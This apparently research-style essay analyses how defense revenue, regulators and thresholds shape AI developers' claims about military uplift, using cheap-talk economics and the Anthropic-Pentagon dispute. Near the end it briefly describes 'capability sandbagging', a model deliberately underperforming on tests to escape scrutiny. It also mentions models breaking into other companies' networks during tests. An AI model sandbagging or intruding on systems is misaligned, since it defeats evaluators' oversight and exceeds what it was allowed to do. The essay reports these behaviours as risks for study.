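GAO compared Teller's and Wood's claims with the laboratory's official ones, but it didn't check either set or decide who was right about the physics. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed with one another. Officials who had heard the claims told an Energy Department investigator that they didn't feel misled. A congressman later called GAO's report biased and demanded that it be retracted, but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

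Secrecy made it much harder for anyone else to judge Teller's claims. When reporters asked which of his statements were wrong, Woodruff said they would never know, because the information was "legitimately classified". In its public report, GAO had to replace Teller's dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so readers can't tell how soon he had promised the weapon. Good news was less closely guarded. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a columnist recalled meeting Teller at an airport in April 1985 and hearing hints that a secret test two weeks earlier had gone well.

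Some of the optimism about the weapon, which the United States never built, came from faulty measurements. That same month Wood briefed the director of the CIA using test results that Livermore found to be incorrect and revised in the summer. GAO (1986) also reported that the laboratory's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of the data. Scientists elsewhere might also have caught the error if the research had been open, but almost everyone who could see the data worked for the laboratory or the government that funded it.

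Outsiders can more easily check an AI developer's claims about a model they have access to. Outside testers have examined the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, but they can't test a version that runs only on a classified military network. If a developer says such a version has transformed its customer's planning, the public is in much the same position as the reporters who questioned Woodruff.

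### Rules that large firms can afford

A developer may also overstate uplift to build a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect established firms because rivals find them harder to meet. Much of the cost of testing, securing and reporting on a model is the same for a small company as for a large one. If these duties cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on them, while one with $40 million spends half. The larger company may gain more from having fewer rivals than it pays to comply. Because officials would reject a direct request to reduce competition, it can instead warn them that advanced models would be dangerous in an enemy's hands, a warning that sounds stronger when it claims higher uplift.

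In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy has come to treat frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones, as the main weapons risk. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The "mirage" is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it.

They trace the belief to research showing that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Officials also found computing power convenient to regulate, because they can count chips and calculations much more easily than judge what someone intends to do with a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set its threshold at 10^26 calculations in training, although it was meant to prevent weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

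According to Gupta and Reddie, much smaller systems built for a single task are already useful as weapons. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest LLMs, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a chip that American export controls have covered. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither Ukraine's models nor software trained on Zhousidun needs close to 10^26 calculations.

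Gupta and Reddie think these rules favor large firms, which can pay for reporting, secure facilities and dealings with evaluators, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't. Large firms also control access to the models, so they can influence what evidence regulators see and which risks regulators take seriously. Countries that can't get enough chips to build their own models may end up renting models from the same firms.

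The examples make a good case that a threshold based on computing power misses some dangerous systems, but they don't show that developers exaggerated military uplift to get the threshold. The paper is about computing policy, not defense revenue, and officials had their own reasons for choosing something they could measure. Such a threshold is also an odd way to keep out small firms, because it exempts anyone who trains a model with less computing power.

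Export controls do not always benefit large technology companies. Chipmakers lose sales when officials treat computing power as a weapons risk, even if some AI developers gain. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework to control exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, partly because of the burden on American industry. In December the administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

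Frontier models may also matter more for targeting than Gupta and Reddie's examples suggest. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Small specialized systems are therefore no longer the only ones used for targeting, though the report doesn't establish how much the model added.

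Khlaaf's criticism of the companies' own forecasts fits this view more directly. The "self-beneficial skewed risks" Khlaaf had in mind included an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Either could benefit a developer. A Pentagon that believes it is in a race has a reason to buy the best models quickly, much as fear of a Soviet breakthrough helped the X-ray laser. A warning that future models could threaten humanity makes today's models sound powerful, and it directs regulators toward frontier models and away from small targeting systems.

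A benefit to the companies isn't evidence that the forecasts are wrong, though. Khlaaf also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic should help design safeguards, citing their recent disclosures that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The same incidents suggest that at least some warnings about AI and hacking were justified. The disclosures are hard to dismiss as advertising because they were embarrassing.

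### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

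Defense revenue does little to explain this proposal, because by the time it was made the Pentagon had left Anthropic out of its procurement deals and was moving its classified work to other companies' models. Anthropic could still gain from regulation that kept competitors out, but so could a developer that had never sold to a military.

One reply to Sacks is that the rules would bind Anthropic too. This is a weak defense of the testing requirements, because a rule can cost a large company money and still protect it from smaller competitors, which have less revenue to spread the cost over. The reply is a better defense of the waiting period. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to build a successor, while competitors a few months behind could use the time to catch up. The power to block training would also first affect the company attempting the most ambitious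 training run, and Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to be in that position.

According to Axios, some of Anthropic's main competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support is consistent with the capture theory, because established firms could all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that people who see the strongest models early are worried by them.

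The other reply is that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is wrong or by how much. Lockheed had a strong motive to exaggerate the F-117's accuracy, and its figure of 80% was 20 to 39 percentage points above GAO's estimate for planned strikes. Someone who dismissed that figure and assumed that the aircraft hit nothing would have been even further from the truth.

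## The view that the direction depends on who is listening and how near a restriction is

On the third view, the direction of the bias depends on the audience and on how near a restriction is. The same developer wants buyers to think its model adds a great deal and regulators to think it adds little, especially when the model is near a threshold for restriction. Toshiba Machine fits this view because it understated the specification to the ministry but not to its Soviet customer. The manufacturers in GAO's Gulf War review also fit, since they overstated their weapons' performance and were mostly addressing buyers and investors.

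A view that allows for errors in both directions could explain almost any claim after the fact. Two results economists published in 1989 help identify when each error is likely.

### One claim heard by two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when listeners can believe a speaker who has something to gain. "Cheap talk" means claims that are free to make, that nobody can verify and that don't commit the speaker to anything. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, but the two listeners don't. Each listener wants to choose whichever of two actions suits the true situation, and the speaker cares about both choices. Everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain, so the listeners ignore a speaker who would make the same claim in either situation.

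Suppose a developer's model provides either high or low uplift. An army will buy the model if it believes the uplift is high, and a regulator who believes the same will restrict the model. The restriction would cost the developer $30 million. The contract would bring in $50 million if the uplift really is high, because the army would renew it, but only $20 million if the uplift is low, because the army would soon cancel.

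A developer that talks only to the army gains by claiming high uplift, and one that talks only to the regulator gains by claiming low uplift, whether or not the claim is true, so neither audience learns anything. This can change if both hear the same claim. For example, claiming high uplift might bring a restriction that costs the developer $30 million, along with a contract worth $50 million if the uplift is high but only $20 million if it is low. Compared with claiming low uplift, the developer would then gain $20 million by claiming high uplift when it is true and lose $10 million when it is false. It would do best by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences could believe it.

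Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". One of their examples is a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't.

The result depends on the contract being worth less when the model adds little. If the army never found out how much the model added, and the contract paid $50 million either way, the developer would always claim high uplift and accept the restriction, so neither audience would learn anything from its public statements.

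A second audience can also make a developer less honest. Suppose that accurate briefings, whether the news is good or bad, are worth $10 million to the developer in future business, because both it and the army want the model used only where it helps. The army can then trust a private briefing. If the regulator is also listening, a developer with a high-uplift model would give up that $10 million to avoid a restriction that would cost it $30 million. It would claim low uplift, just as a developer with a low-uplift model would, so the army could no longer rely on the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and compare it to letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the candidate will read them. A confidential briefing to a defense ministry is therefore not necessarily less honest than a public statement.

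Even when a public claim would be truthful, the developer may prefer not to make one. Without a claim, the army might buy anyway for fear of missing out, and the regulator might do nothing because it restricts models only on evidence. The developer in the first example would then get the contract without the restriction, making $50 million instead of $20 million if the uplift was high, and $20 million instead of nothing if it was low. Farrell and Gibbons point out that a speaker in this position may refuse to speak in public. They describe a boss who won't tell two employees which of them will be promoted, because both will stay as long as they have hope. A developer benefits in the same way if it never tests for military uplift.

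The predictions did fairly well in a laboratory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play these games for small sums of money. The speaker saw whether a computer had chosen heads or tails and then sent a message that could be true or false. In the game designed to produce mutual discipline, speakers told the truth 43% of the time to one listener alone and 63% of the time to the other. Messages that carried no information would be true 50% of the time. When both listeners heard the same message, speakers told the truth 94% of the time.

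Adding a listener whose interests conflicted with the speaker's reduced truth-telling from 97% to 80%. The theory predicted that this effect, called subversion, would reduce it to 50%.

Listeners also made the mistake of distrusting honest public messages. In one game, the speaker had a strong reason to be honest with the first listener and a weaker reason to mislead the second. Speakers told the truth in public 92% of the time, but the second listener acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think the second listeners considered their own conflict with the speaker and ignored the first listener. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by dismissing a public claim because the developer would like to mislead regulators, while overlooking a buyer who gives the developer a reason to be honest.

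The students could see the payoffs on the screen, but a regulator usually doesn't know what a military contract is worth to a developer or how much the developer would lose from a restriction. The regulator therefore can't easily tell whether a second audience is making the developer's claims more or less honest.

Uplift is also a matter of degree. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) model the truth as a number between 0 and 1. They found that a speaker addressing two listeners in public should act as if there were only one, whose preferences lie between theirs. In one of their examples, one listener wants to act 0.5 higher than the speaker would like, and the other wants to act 0.5 lower. The speaker can't credibly tell either of them anything in private, but it can tell them the whole truth in public because their disagreements cancel out. If the first listener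 agreed with the speaker completely and the second still differed by 0.5, the speaker could be fully honest with the first in private but could not credibly tell the two anything in public.

In Farrell and Gibbons's version, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together, but this isn't true in general. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of speaker instead of two and found cases in which listeners could learn something in private even though no public claim was credible.

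### Incentives that change direction

A speaker with only one listener can still be tempted to overstate in some circumstances and understate in others. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington described such a case in *Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems* (1989). Most research on regulated firms, by contrast, deals with those that always want to misreport in the same direction, usually by exaggerating their costs.

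In Lewis and Sappington's case, a regulator sets the terms for a firm without knowing its cost per unit or its fixed cost, which the firm pays however much it produces. The regulator does know that a firm with a higher unit cost has a lower fixed cost. A firm that exaggerates its unit cost therefore also understates its fixed cost.

Suppose that for each dollar a firm adds to its claimed unit cost, it receives a dollar more per unit but $100 less for fixed costs. A firm with a low unit cost can sell at a lower price, so it might sell 150 units and gain $50 by overstating that cost by a dollar. A firm with a high unit cost might sell only 60 units and gain $40 by understating it by a dollar.

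Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, call incentives countervailing when the true value determines whether the firm would rather overstate or understate it. They prove that this happens only if the two incentives cancel out at some value between the extremes. In the example, a firm selling 100 units would have that value.

A developer is in a similar position because claiming more uplift earns it more from buyers but may bring more restrictions. But Lewis and Sappington were studying how a regulator should respond to these temptations. Their regulator sets payments in advance so that the firm gains nothing by lying, and to do this at low cost it gives the same terms to a range of firms in the middle. Their companion paper, *Inflexible Rules in Incentive Problems* (1989), uses the same idea to explain why contracts tend to contain standard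 terms that allow few exceptions. An army and a regulator that set their terms separately don't give a developer this reason to be honest.

### A worked example with a threshold

The following example and its numbers are invented, not results from the economics papers. A developer knows its model's true uplift is u points and publicly reports r points. It gains p for each point it reports, because buyers pay for uplift. It loses L if r reaches a threshold T, because a restriction then applies. It also loses (k/2)(r − u)² for inaccuracy, so doubling the error quadruples this loss.

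*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses a cost that grows in much the same way. Kartik gives several reasons why people who misreport would face this cost, including penalties if an audit catches them, the work of falsifying evidence and a dislike of lying.

Let p = 2, k = 2, L = 9 and T = 6. The developer's payoff is then 2r − (r − u)², minus 9 if r is 6 or more.

Without the restriction, each additional point reported would bring in 2 and raise the cost of inaccuracy at a rate of 2(r − u). The developer should raise its report until these are equal, at r = u + 1, so it overstates by one point, or p/k in general. A developer whose true uplift is below 5 can do this and remain under the threshold.

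When u is 5 or more, reporting u + 1 would trigger the restriction, but the developer can avoid it by reporting just under 6, say 5.99. The payoff before any restriction can be written as 2u + 1 − (r − u − 1)². The squared term is zero at r = u + 1 and almost exactly (u − 5)² when the report is just under 6, so holding the report down lowers the payoff by about (u − 5)². The restriction would lower it by 9. The developer will therefore report just under 6 as long as (u − 5)² is less than 9, which is true until u reaches 8.

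A report of just under 6 is an overstatement if the true uplift is between 5 and 6, and an understatement of up to two points if the true uplift is between 6 and 8. A developer whose model is above 8 would have to understate by more than two points to avoid the restriction, so it prefers to overstate by reporting u + 1 and accept the restriction.

Now suppose the developer reports to the army and the regulator separately, neither learns what the other heard, and each report carries its own penalty for inaccuracy. If the true uplift is 7, the developer tells the army 8. It gains nothing by giving the regulator a high figure, so without the threshold it would report 7 truthfully. But with the threshold, reporting 7 would reduce its payoff by 9, while reporting just under 6 reduces it by about 1, so it reports just under 6. The developer therefore overstates uplift to the army and understates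 it to the regulator, and its payoff is about 14, compared with 11 from a single public report.

Private reports are worse for the regulator in one respect. The developer understates its model's uplift to the regulator whenever the true figure is between 6 and 9, whereas in public reports it stops understating at 8 because buyers are also listening, which gives it a reason to report a higher figure.

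A restriction may also help the developer. If it creates a regulatory moat worth 4, a developer whose usual report would fall short of the threshold may raise its report to reach it. Doing so costs (u − 5)², which is less than 4 if the true uplift u is between 3 and 5, so developers in that range report 6. A developer with a true uplift just over 3 overstates it by almost three points, and no developer understates.

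| True uplift | Public report if the restriction costs 9 | Private report to the army | Private report to the regulator | Public report if the restriction brings 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 5.5 | just under 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | just under 6 | 8 | just under 6 | 8 |
| 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | just under 6 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The effect of defense revenue depends on whether a restriction would take it away. Sales to the developer's own armed forces would usually survive an export control, so they raise p, the developer's gain from each point of uplift it reports. If p were 0, the developer would report truthfully when the true uplift was up to 6 and understate it between 6 and 9. With p at 2, it understates only between 6 and 8, and with p at 6, it never does. In that last case, it would normally report three points more than the true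 uplift, and once the true uplift passes 6, it would rather accept the restriction than report a lower figure to avoid it.

Sales to foreign armies also raise p, but an export control could end them, so they raise L too. If L rose from 9 to 16 while p stayed at 2, the developer would keep understating until the true uplift reached 9. Investors who like hearing about military success also raise p, even if no army has paid for anything, so a developer that gave up its defense revenue would still face some pressure to overstate.

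### Reports that cluster below a threshold

If many developers behaved like the one in the example, their reports would cluster around the threshold of 6. Take 100 models whose true uplift is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Honest reports would put about 30 of them between 6 and 9. If the restriction cost developers 9, they would report those 30 at just under 6, leaving none between 6 and 9. If the restriction were a moat worth 4, they would report 20 models at exactly 6 and none between 4 and 6. A cluster just below the threshold therefore suggests that developers are avoiding the restriction, and a cluster at or just above it suggests that they want it.

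The pattern would be hard to see in practice because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a threshold such as "material uplift" has no number for reports to cluster below. A vague threshold also gives the developer another way to avoid the restriction. If its model's true uplift is 7 and it can persuade officials, or itself, that "material" means 8.5, it can report 8 to everyone and remain unrestricted. Its payoff is then 15, compared with 11 if it keeps its report under a fixed threshold. The lack of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that developers are reporting honestly.

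A cluster can also have an innocent explanation. A developer that knows where the threshold is may leave certain data out of training, or remove abilities afterwards, until the model really is below 6. Its report would then be accurate, and the rule would have worked as intended.

The understatement might even come from the AI model. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a risk called "capability sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests and so stays under a threshold that would bring more scrutiny. The developer could then report the score honestly and still greatly understate what the model can do.

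The example assumes that the developer knows its model's true uplift, which it can find out only by testing. Suppose a quick test gives 5.5 and better elicitation would give 7. A developer that stops after the quick test can report just under 6 and believe it is exaggerating slightly. It is understating by about a point, though its staff could sincerely deny any intention to mislead. Developers whose first result is above 6 have more reason to look for faults in the test. If developers correct errors only when the result is unwelcome, their reports will be too low on average, even though each correction is justified.

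### Listeners who discount what they hear

The buyers and regulators in the worked example take the developer's report at face value. The army pays for every point in the report, and the regulator acts on the number it is given. An army that understood the developer's incentives would conclude from a reported 5 that the true figure was 4.

Kartik shows that exaggeration can continue even when it fools nobody. The listener expects an inflated claim and corrects for it. If a developer with a true uplift of 4 reported 4, the army would take it to mean 3, so the developer keeps exaggerating even though inaccuracy harms it. He compares this to stock analysts, who tend to give inflated recommendations when their employers also do business with the companies they cover.

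Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an audience in which some people take claims literally and others work out the truth. The speaker inflates its claims but deceives only the credulous listeners. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, also find that when a listener may be naive, the speaker inflates its claims and the listener's decision is biased. Whether an overstatement in a sales brochure leads the army to overpay therefore depends on whether its buyers can correct for the exaggeration, which is harder if they can't test the product.

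Discounting would do more to break up the cluster below the threshold. In the example, a report of just under 6 comes from a developer whose true uplift is anywhere between 5 and 8. If all values are equally likely, the average is 6.5, and two-thirds of these models are actually above the threshold. A regulator that realized this and was free to use its judgment would restrict every model with a report just under 6, so developers would no longer have a reason to report that value.

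The cluster can persist if the law ties the restriction to the reported number. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case in company accounts. Companies want investors to think their profits are high, but higher reported profits also mean higher taxes. During the inflation of the 1970s, many companies were slow to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered both their reported profits and their taxes, which surprised economists who were thinking only about tax. Farrell and Gibbons explain that reporting profits isn't cheap talk, because a company's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports and not just on what tax officials believe. Like a tax office that has to accept a company's accounts, a regulator bound by a reported score can suspect an understatement but can't act on it.

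Developers may also be less calculating than the one in the example. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which analyzes how regulators can set rules for AI companies that know more than the regulators do, also assumes that companies maximize their expected gains, but it acknowledges that real ones may be averse to risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate with each other. A cautious developer that wasn't sure how officials would read its results might report 5 instead of 5.99, which would make the understatement larger and the cluster harder to spot. A developer whose engineers refused to sign a false report would have a much higher k than in the example. If k were 200, it would overstate by only a hundredth of a point and understate only when the true uplift was between 6 and about 6.3.

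### Large claims about strategy and small ones about hazards

Speaking in public can make a developer more honest only if both audiences care about the same claim. A developer can avoid that pressure by making a different claim for each audience. It might say that AI will decide the next war and that countries that fail to adopt it will lose, then add that its own model gives little help to anyone trying to build a chemical weapon. Generals will pay attention to the first claim and regulators to the second. The claims are consistent, and both may be true.

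The two claims also differ in how easily others can check them. A forecast about the next war is vague and may not be proved wrong for decades, so a developer can exaggerate it with little risk. A claim about chemical weapons refers to a test that someone else might repeat. Large errors are therefore more likely in the strategic claim, but a small error in the hazard claim can matter more if the result is near a threshold.

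Suppose the model's true strategic value is 4 points and its true hazard is 6.5. Exaggerating strategic value costs the developer half as much as in the earlier example, so k is 1. With p at 2, the developer claims a strategic value of 6. Nobody pays the developer for a high hazard score, and a score of 6 or more would trigger the restriction, so it reports a hazard just under 6. It can publish both figures on the same page. An observer who averaged the two errors would conclude that the developer exaggerates by about three-quarters of a point, and would miss the half-point understatement that kept the model free of the restriction.

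## The view that defense revenue is too small to matter

The first three views assume that a developer cares enough about military sales for them to affect what it believes or says. The fourth view holds that it doesn't, because it earns nearly all its money elsewhere. On this view, developers may still misjudge military uplift, but they would make much the same errors without any military sales.

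### The contracts compared with the companies' revenue

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if spent evenly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the amended prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. The Pentagon's $25 million would have been about 0.15% of that. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours, and the $2 million that the Pentagon committed at the time of the award in about 15 minutes.

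The company was much smaller when it signed. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been 1.8% of sales, about twelve times the later share. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the original prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The contract therefore probably seemed more important to the people who negotiated it than it looks from the 2026 figures, although 1.8% is still a small share.

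The contracts were also small for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI put its annual revenue at about $10 billion in June 2025, the month its agreement began. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million within a year, that would have been about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. The same amount would have been less than 0.1% of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024.

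SpaceX, which owns xAI, fits this view less well. It launches military satellites and sells satellite communications to the armed forces, so defense almost certainly makes up a much larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. Little of that money depends on how good xAI's models are, but an executive who wants to keep the launch contracts has a reason to keep the Pentagon happy with the models too.

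The 2025 ceilings leave out other defense revenue. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ceilings also exclude Google's sales of cloud computing to the Pentagon and the procurement deals of May 2026.

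Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, came closer to giving a total in a March 2026 declaration to the same court. The company was suing over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Rao estimated what the label might cost. If customers stopped using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but kept using it for everything else, he wrote, "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces the declaration at length.

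Anthropic earned $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If "hundreds of millions" means between $200 million and $900 million, Pentagon work was worth 0.6% to 2.7% of that, and it will be a smaller share of full-year revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts alone reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so a finance chief could reasonably spend more time on them than on the Pentagon.

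### What else could bias a developer

Civilian sales can give a developer a reason to understate uplift, as they did for Nvidia. A restriction that stopped 1% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost it $170 million, nearly seven times a full quarter's payment under the Pentagon agreement.

Pressure to overstate can come from investors. Rao told the court that Anthropic had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models but had raised more than $60 billion from investors, or 300 times the Pentagon ceiling. According to the declaration, they invest because they believe the company's models "will remain at or near the frontier". A developer that depends on their confidence has a strong reason to make its models sound powerful.

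Rivalry between developers adds to this, even when they have no military contracts. If one company announces that its model plans an operation in half the usual time, a competitor that reports a 10% time saving may lose business customers and engineers, who will assume that the first model is better at everything.

Conviction could also explain some overstatement. People who join an AI company often expect the technology to change the world, and they may treat a doubtful result from a planning trial as the first sign of that change. There is some evidence that conviction can outweigh defense revenue. Anthropic says it gave up more revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party than its Pentagon agreement was worth. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also refused in February 2026 to drop two limits on military use, after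 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he would label it a supply-chain risk if it didn't agree.

That refusal is good evidence that the company's leaders would give up defense revenue for something they cared about, but it is weaker evidence about the company's estimates of uplift. The leaders made one visible decision about contract terms, whereas an estimate depends on many small decisions by staff, such as which baseline to use and when to stop testing. Staff could still make those decisions in ways that consistently raise or lower the estimate, even if the leaders hold firm on contract terms.

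A developer can misstate military uplift through honest error, without any motive to do so. Suppose it times 20 officers on a task, ten with the model and ten without. The true saving is 10 hours, but officers differ in speed, with a standard deviation of 10 hours within each group. In roughly a third of such trials, the measured saving would differ from the true one by more than about four and a half hours. One company might honestly report a saving of 15 hours and another a saving of five.

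Errors from small samples should fall on both sides of the truth over many trials, but other honest errors don't. If officers in the control group quietly use an AI tool they already have at home, they work faster, and the trial understates uplift relative to having no AI. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that baselines were shifting in much this way. A consistent lean in developers' estimates is therefore not enough to show that income caused it.

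### What the Pentagon can cost a company

One reply is that the Pentagon's influence goes well beyond what it buys. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

Rao estimated the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, but raised that to "multiple billions" after including customers who might drop Anthropic altogether to protect their own government contracts. Rao expected defense contractors and other companies that depended on the Pentagon to be the most cautious, and estimated that revenue from them could fall by 50% to 100%. An investor also told Rao that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

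Some of the customers who hesitated were outside the defense business. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters summary of the court filings, reports that the label disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. A business partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

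The relative size of these amounts depends on which quarter's revenue they are compared with. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when its executives wrote their declarations, and $17 billion in the third. The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to get a yearly rate.

| What was at stake | Dollars a year | Share of revenue at the rate of early 2026 | Share at the rate of the third quarter |
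|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Pentagon agreement, if fully spent | $100 million | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| All expected public-sector sales, including civilian agencies | over $500 million | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Total possible loss, taking "multiple billions" as $2 billion | $2 billion | 11% | 3% |

A company that stands to lose a tenth of its revenue will take that seriously. But Anthropic's executives made these estimates while asking a court to suspend the label, which gave them a reason to estimate high. Nobody knows how large the losses would have been, because the court issued an injunction on 26 March that limited the label's immediate effects. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then more than tripled by the autumn. It might have grown faster without the Pentagon dispute, but the dispute evidently didn't drive most customers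 away.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about how the military could use Claude, so the punishment also had little to do with estimates of uplift. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting three days before the first announcement. The case still gives other developers a reason to avoid annoying the Pentagon in public. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned the court that the government's actions could chill "professional debate" about the technology.

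The threat of punishment is a plausible source of bias, but its direction depends on what the Pentagon does not want said. If staff become reluctant to discuss how often a military model fails, the public will hear too high an estimate of its uplift. The estimate may be too low if they become reluctant to warn that the same model would help an enemy.

Much of the money at risk was not defense revenue either. A bank that cuts its spending on Claude is a civilian customer, and the government could put the same label on a developer that had never sold anything to the military. The episode is good evidence of the government's power over AI companies, but weaker evidence about whether a company that sells to the military judges uplift differently from one that doesn't.

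### Contracts that a company hopes to win

Future sales are a better reason to think the fourth view underestimates developers' financial stake in defense work. A developer that exaggerates in a pilot project may be trying to win much larger orders later. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, told the court that the annual rate of sales to public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Ramasamy's team expected this business to grow to multiple billions of dollars within five years, according to The Standard.

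Unnamed insiders cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) estimated that Anthropic could lose "tens of billions of dollars" in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years if it stayed blacklisted. If that meant $20 billion over five years, the loss would be $4 billion a year, 40 times as much as the 2025 agreement. That is about 6% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, which is harder to dismiss than the agreement's 0.15%.

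The article doesn't show how the insiders reached this figure. They also said that Anthropic's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than any rival's, and people who think so highly of a product may overestimate what customers will pay for it. But even a wrong forecast can affect the judgment of a manager who believes it.

A contract that is a small share of a company's total revenue can also matter a lot to the people working on it. Ramasamy expected the label to cost more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon contracts, out of public-sector sales of more than $500 million. That is very roughly 30% of what the team hoped to sell. An employee whose targets and promotion depend on those sales has far more to lose than the company-wide figure of less than 1% suggests.

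Similarly, Toshiba Machine's much larger parent company hardly needed the Soviet contract, but the managers who falsified the export forms worked for Toshiba Machine itself. Kongsberg's smaller share went to a division close to bankruptcy.

How much defense revenue affects an AI developer's estimate of military uplift depends on who makes the estimate. If the sales team writes the brochure for military buyers, its sales targets could easily affect the claims in it. A separate team that tests models for help with biological weapons may not know or care how the sales team is doing. An executive who supervises both teams could still pass the pressure on, for example by cutting the time available for testing.

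A small reward can also produce a large overstatement if the penalty for being wrong is small. In the worked example with a threshold, a developer under no threat of restriction overstated uplift by p/k, where p is its gain from each reported point and k is the penalty for inaccuracy. With p and k both at 2, the overstatement was one point. If defense revenue were a hundredth as important, p would be 0.02 and the overstatement would be 0.01 points. But if the model ran only on a classified network and almost nobody could check the claim, k might also fall to 0.02, and the developer would again overstate uplift by one point.

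### Small stakes and sincere judgments

The worked example treats biased reporting as a calculated choice, and someone making that calculation may well ignore 0.15% of revenue. But people can also favor their own side without noticing, and two experiments suggest they do this even when they have very little to gain.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the same evidence from a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was asking for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each pair then tried to agree on a settlement, knowing that delay would cost them both money. If they failed, they had to accept the award of a real judge who had read the same evidence.

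Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. They had no reason to bluff, since the other side wouldn't see the answer. But when participants knew their role before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more on average than those playing the driver. About 28% of these pairs failed to settle.

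Other participants learned their role only after reading the file. Among them, the gap between the two sides was about $7,000, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups read the same evidence and bargained for money, so the difference suggests that people who already had a side gave more weight to the evidence that favored it as they read.

A developer's staff are in a similar position, since they know which company they work for before they see a test result. They too may look harder for faults in results they dislike, and sincerely believe they are being careful.

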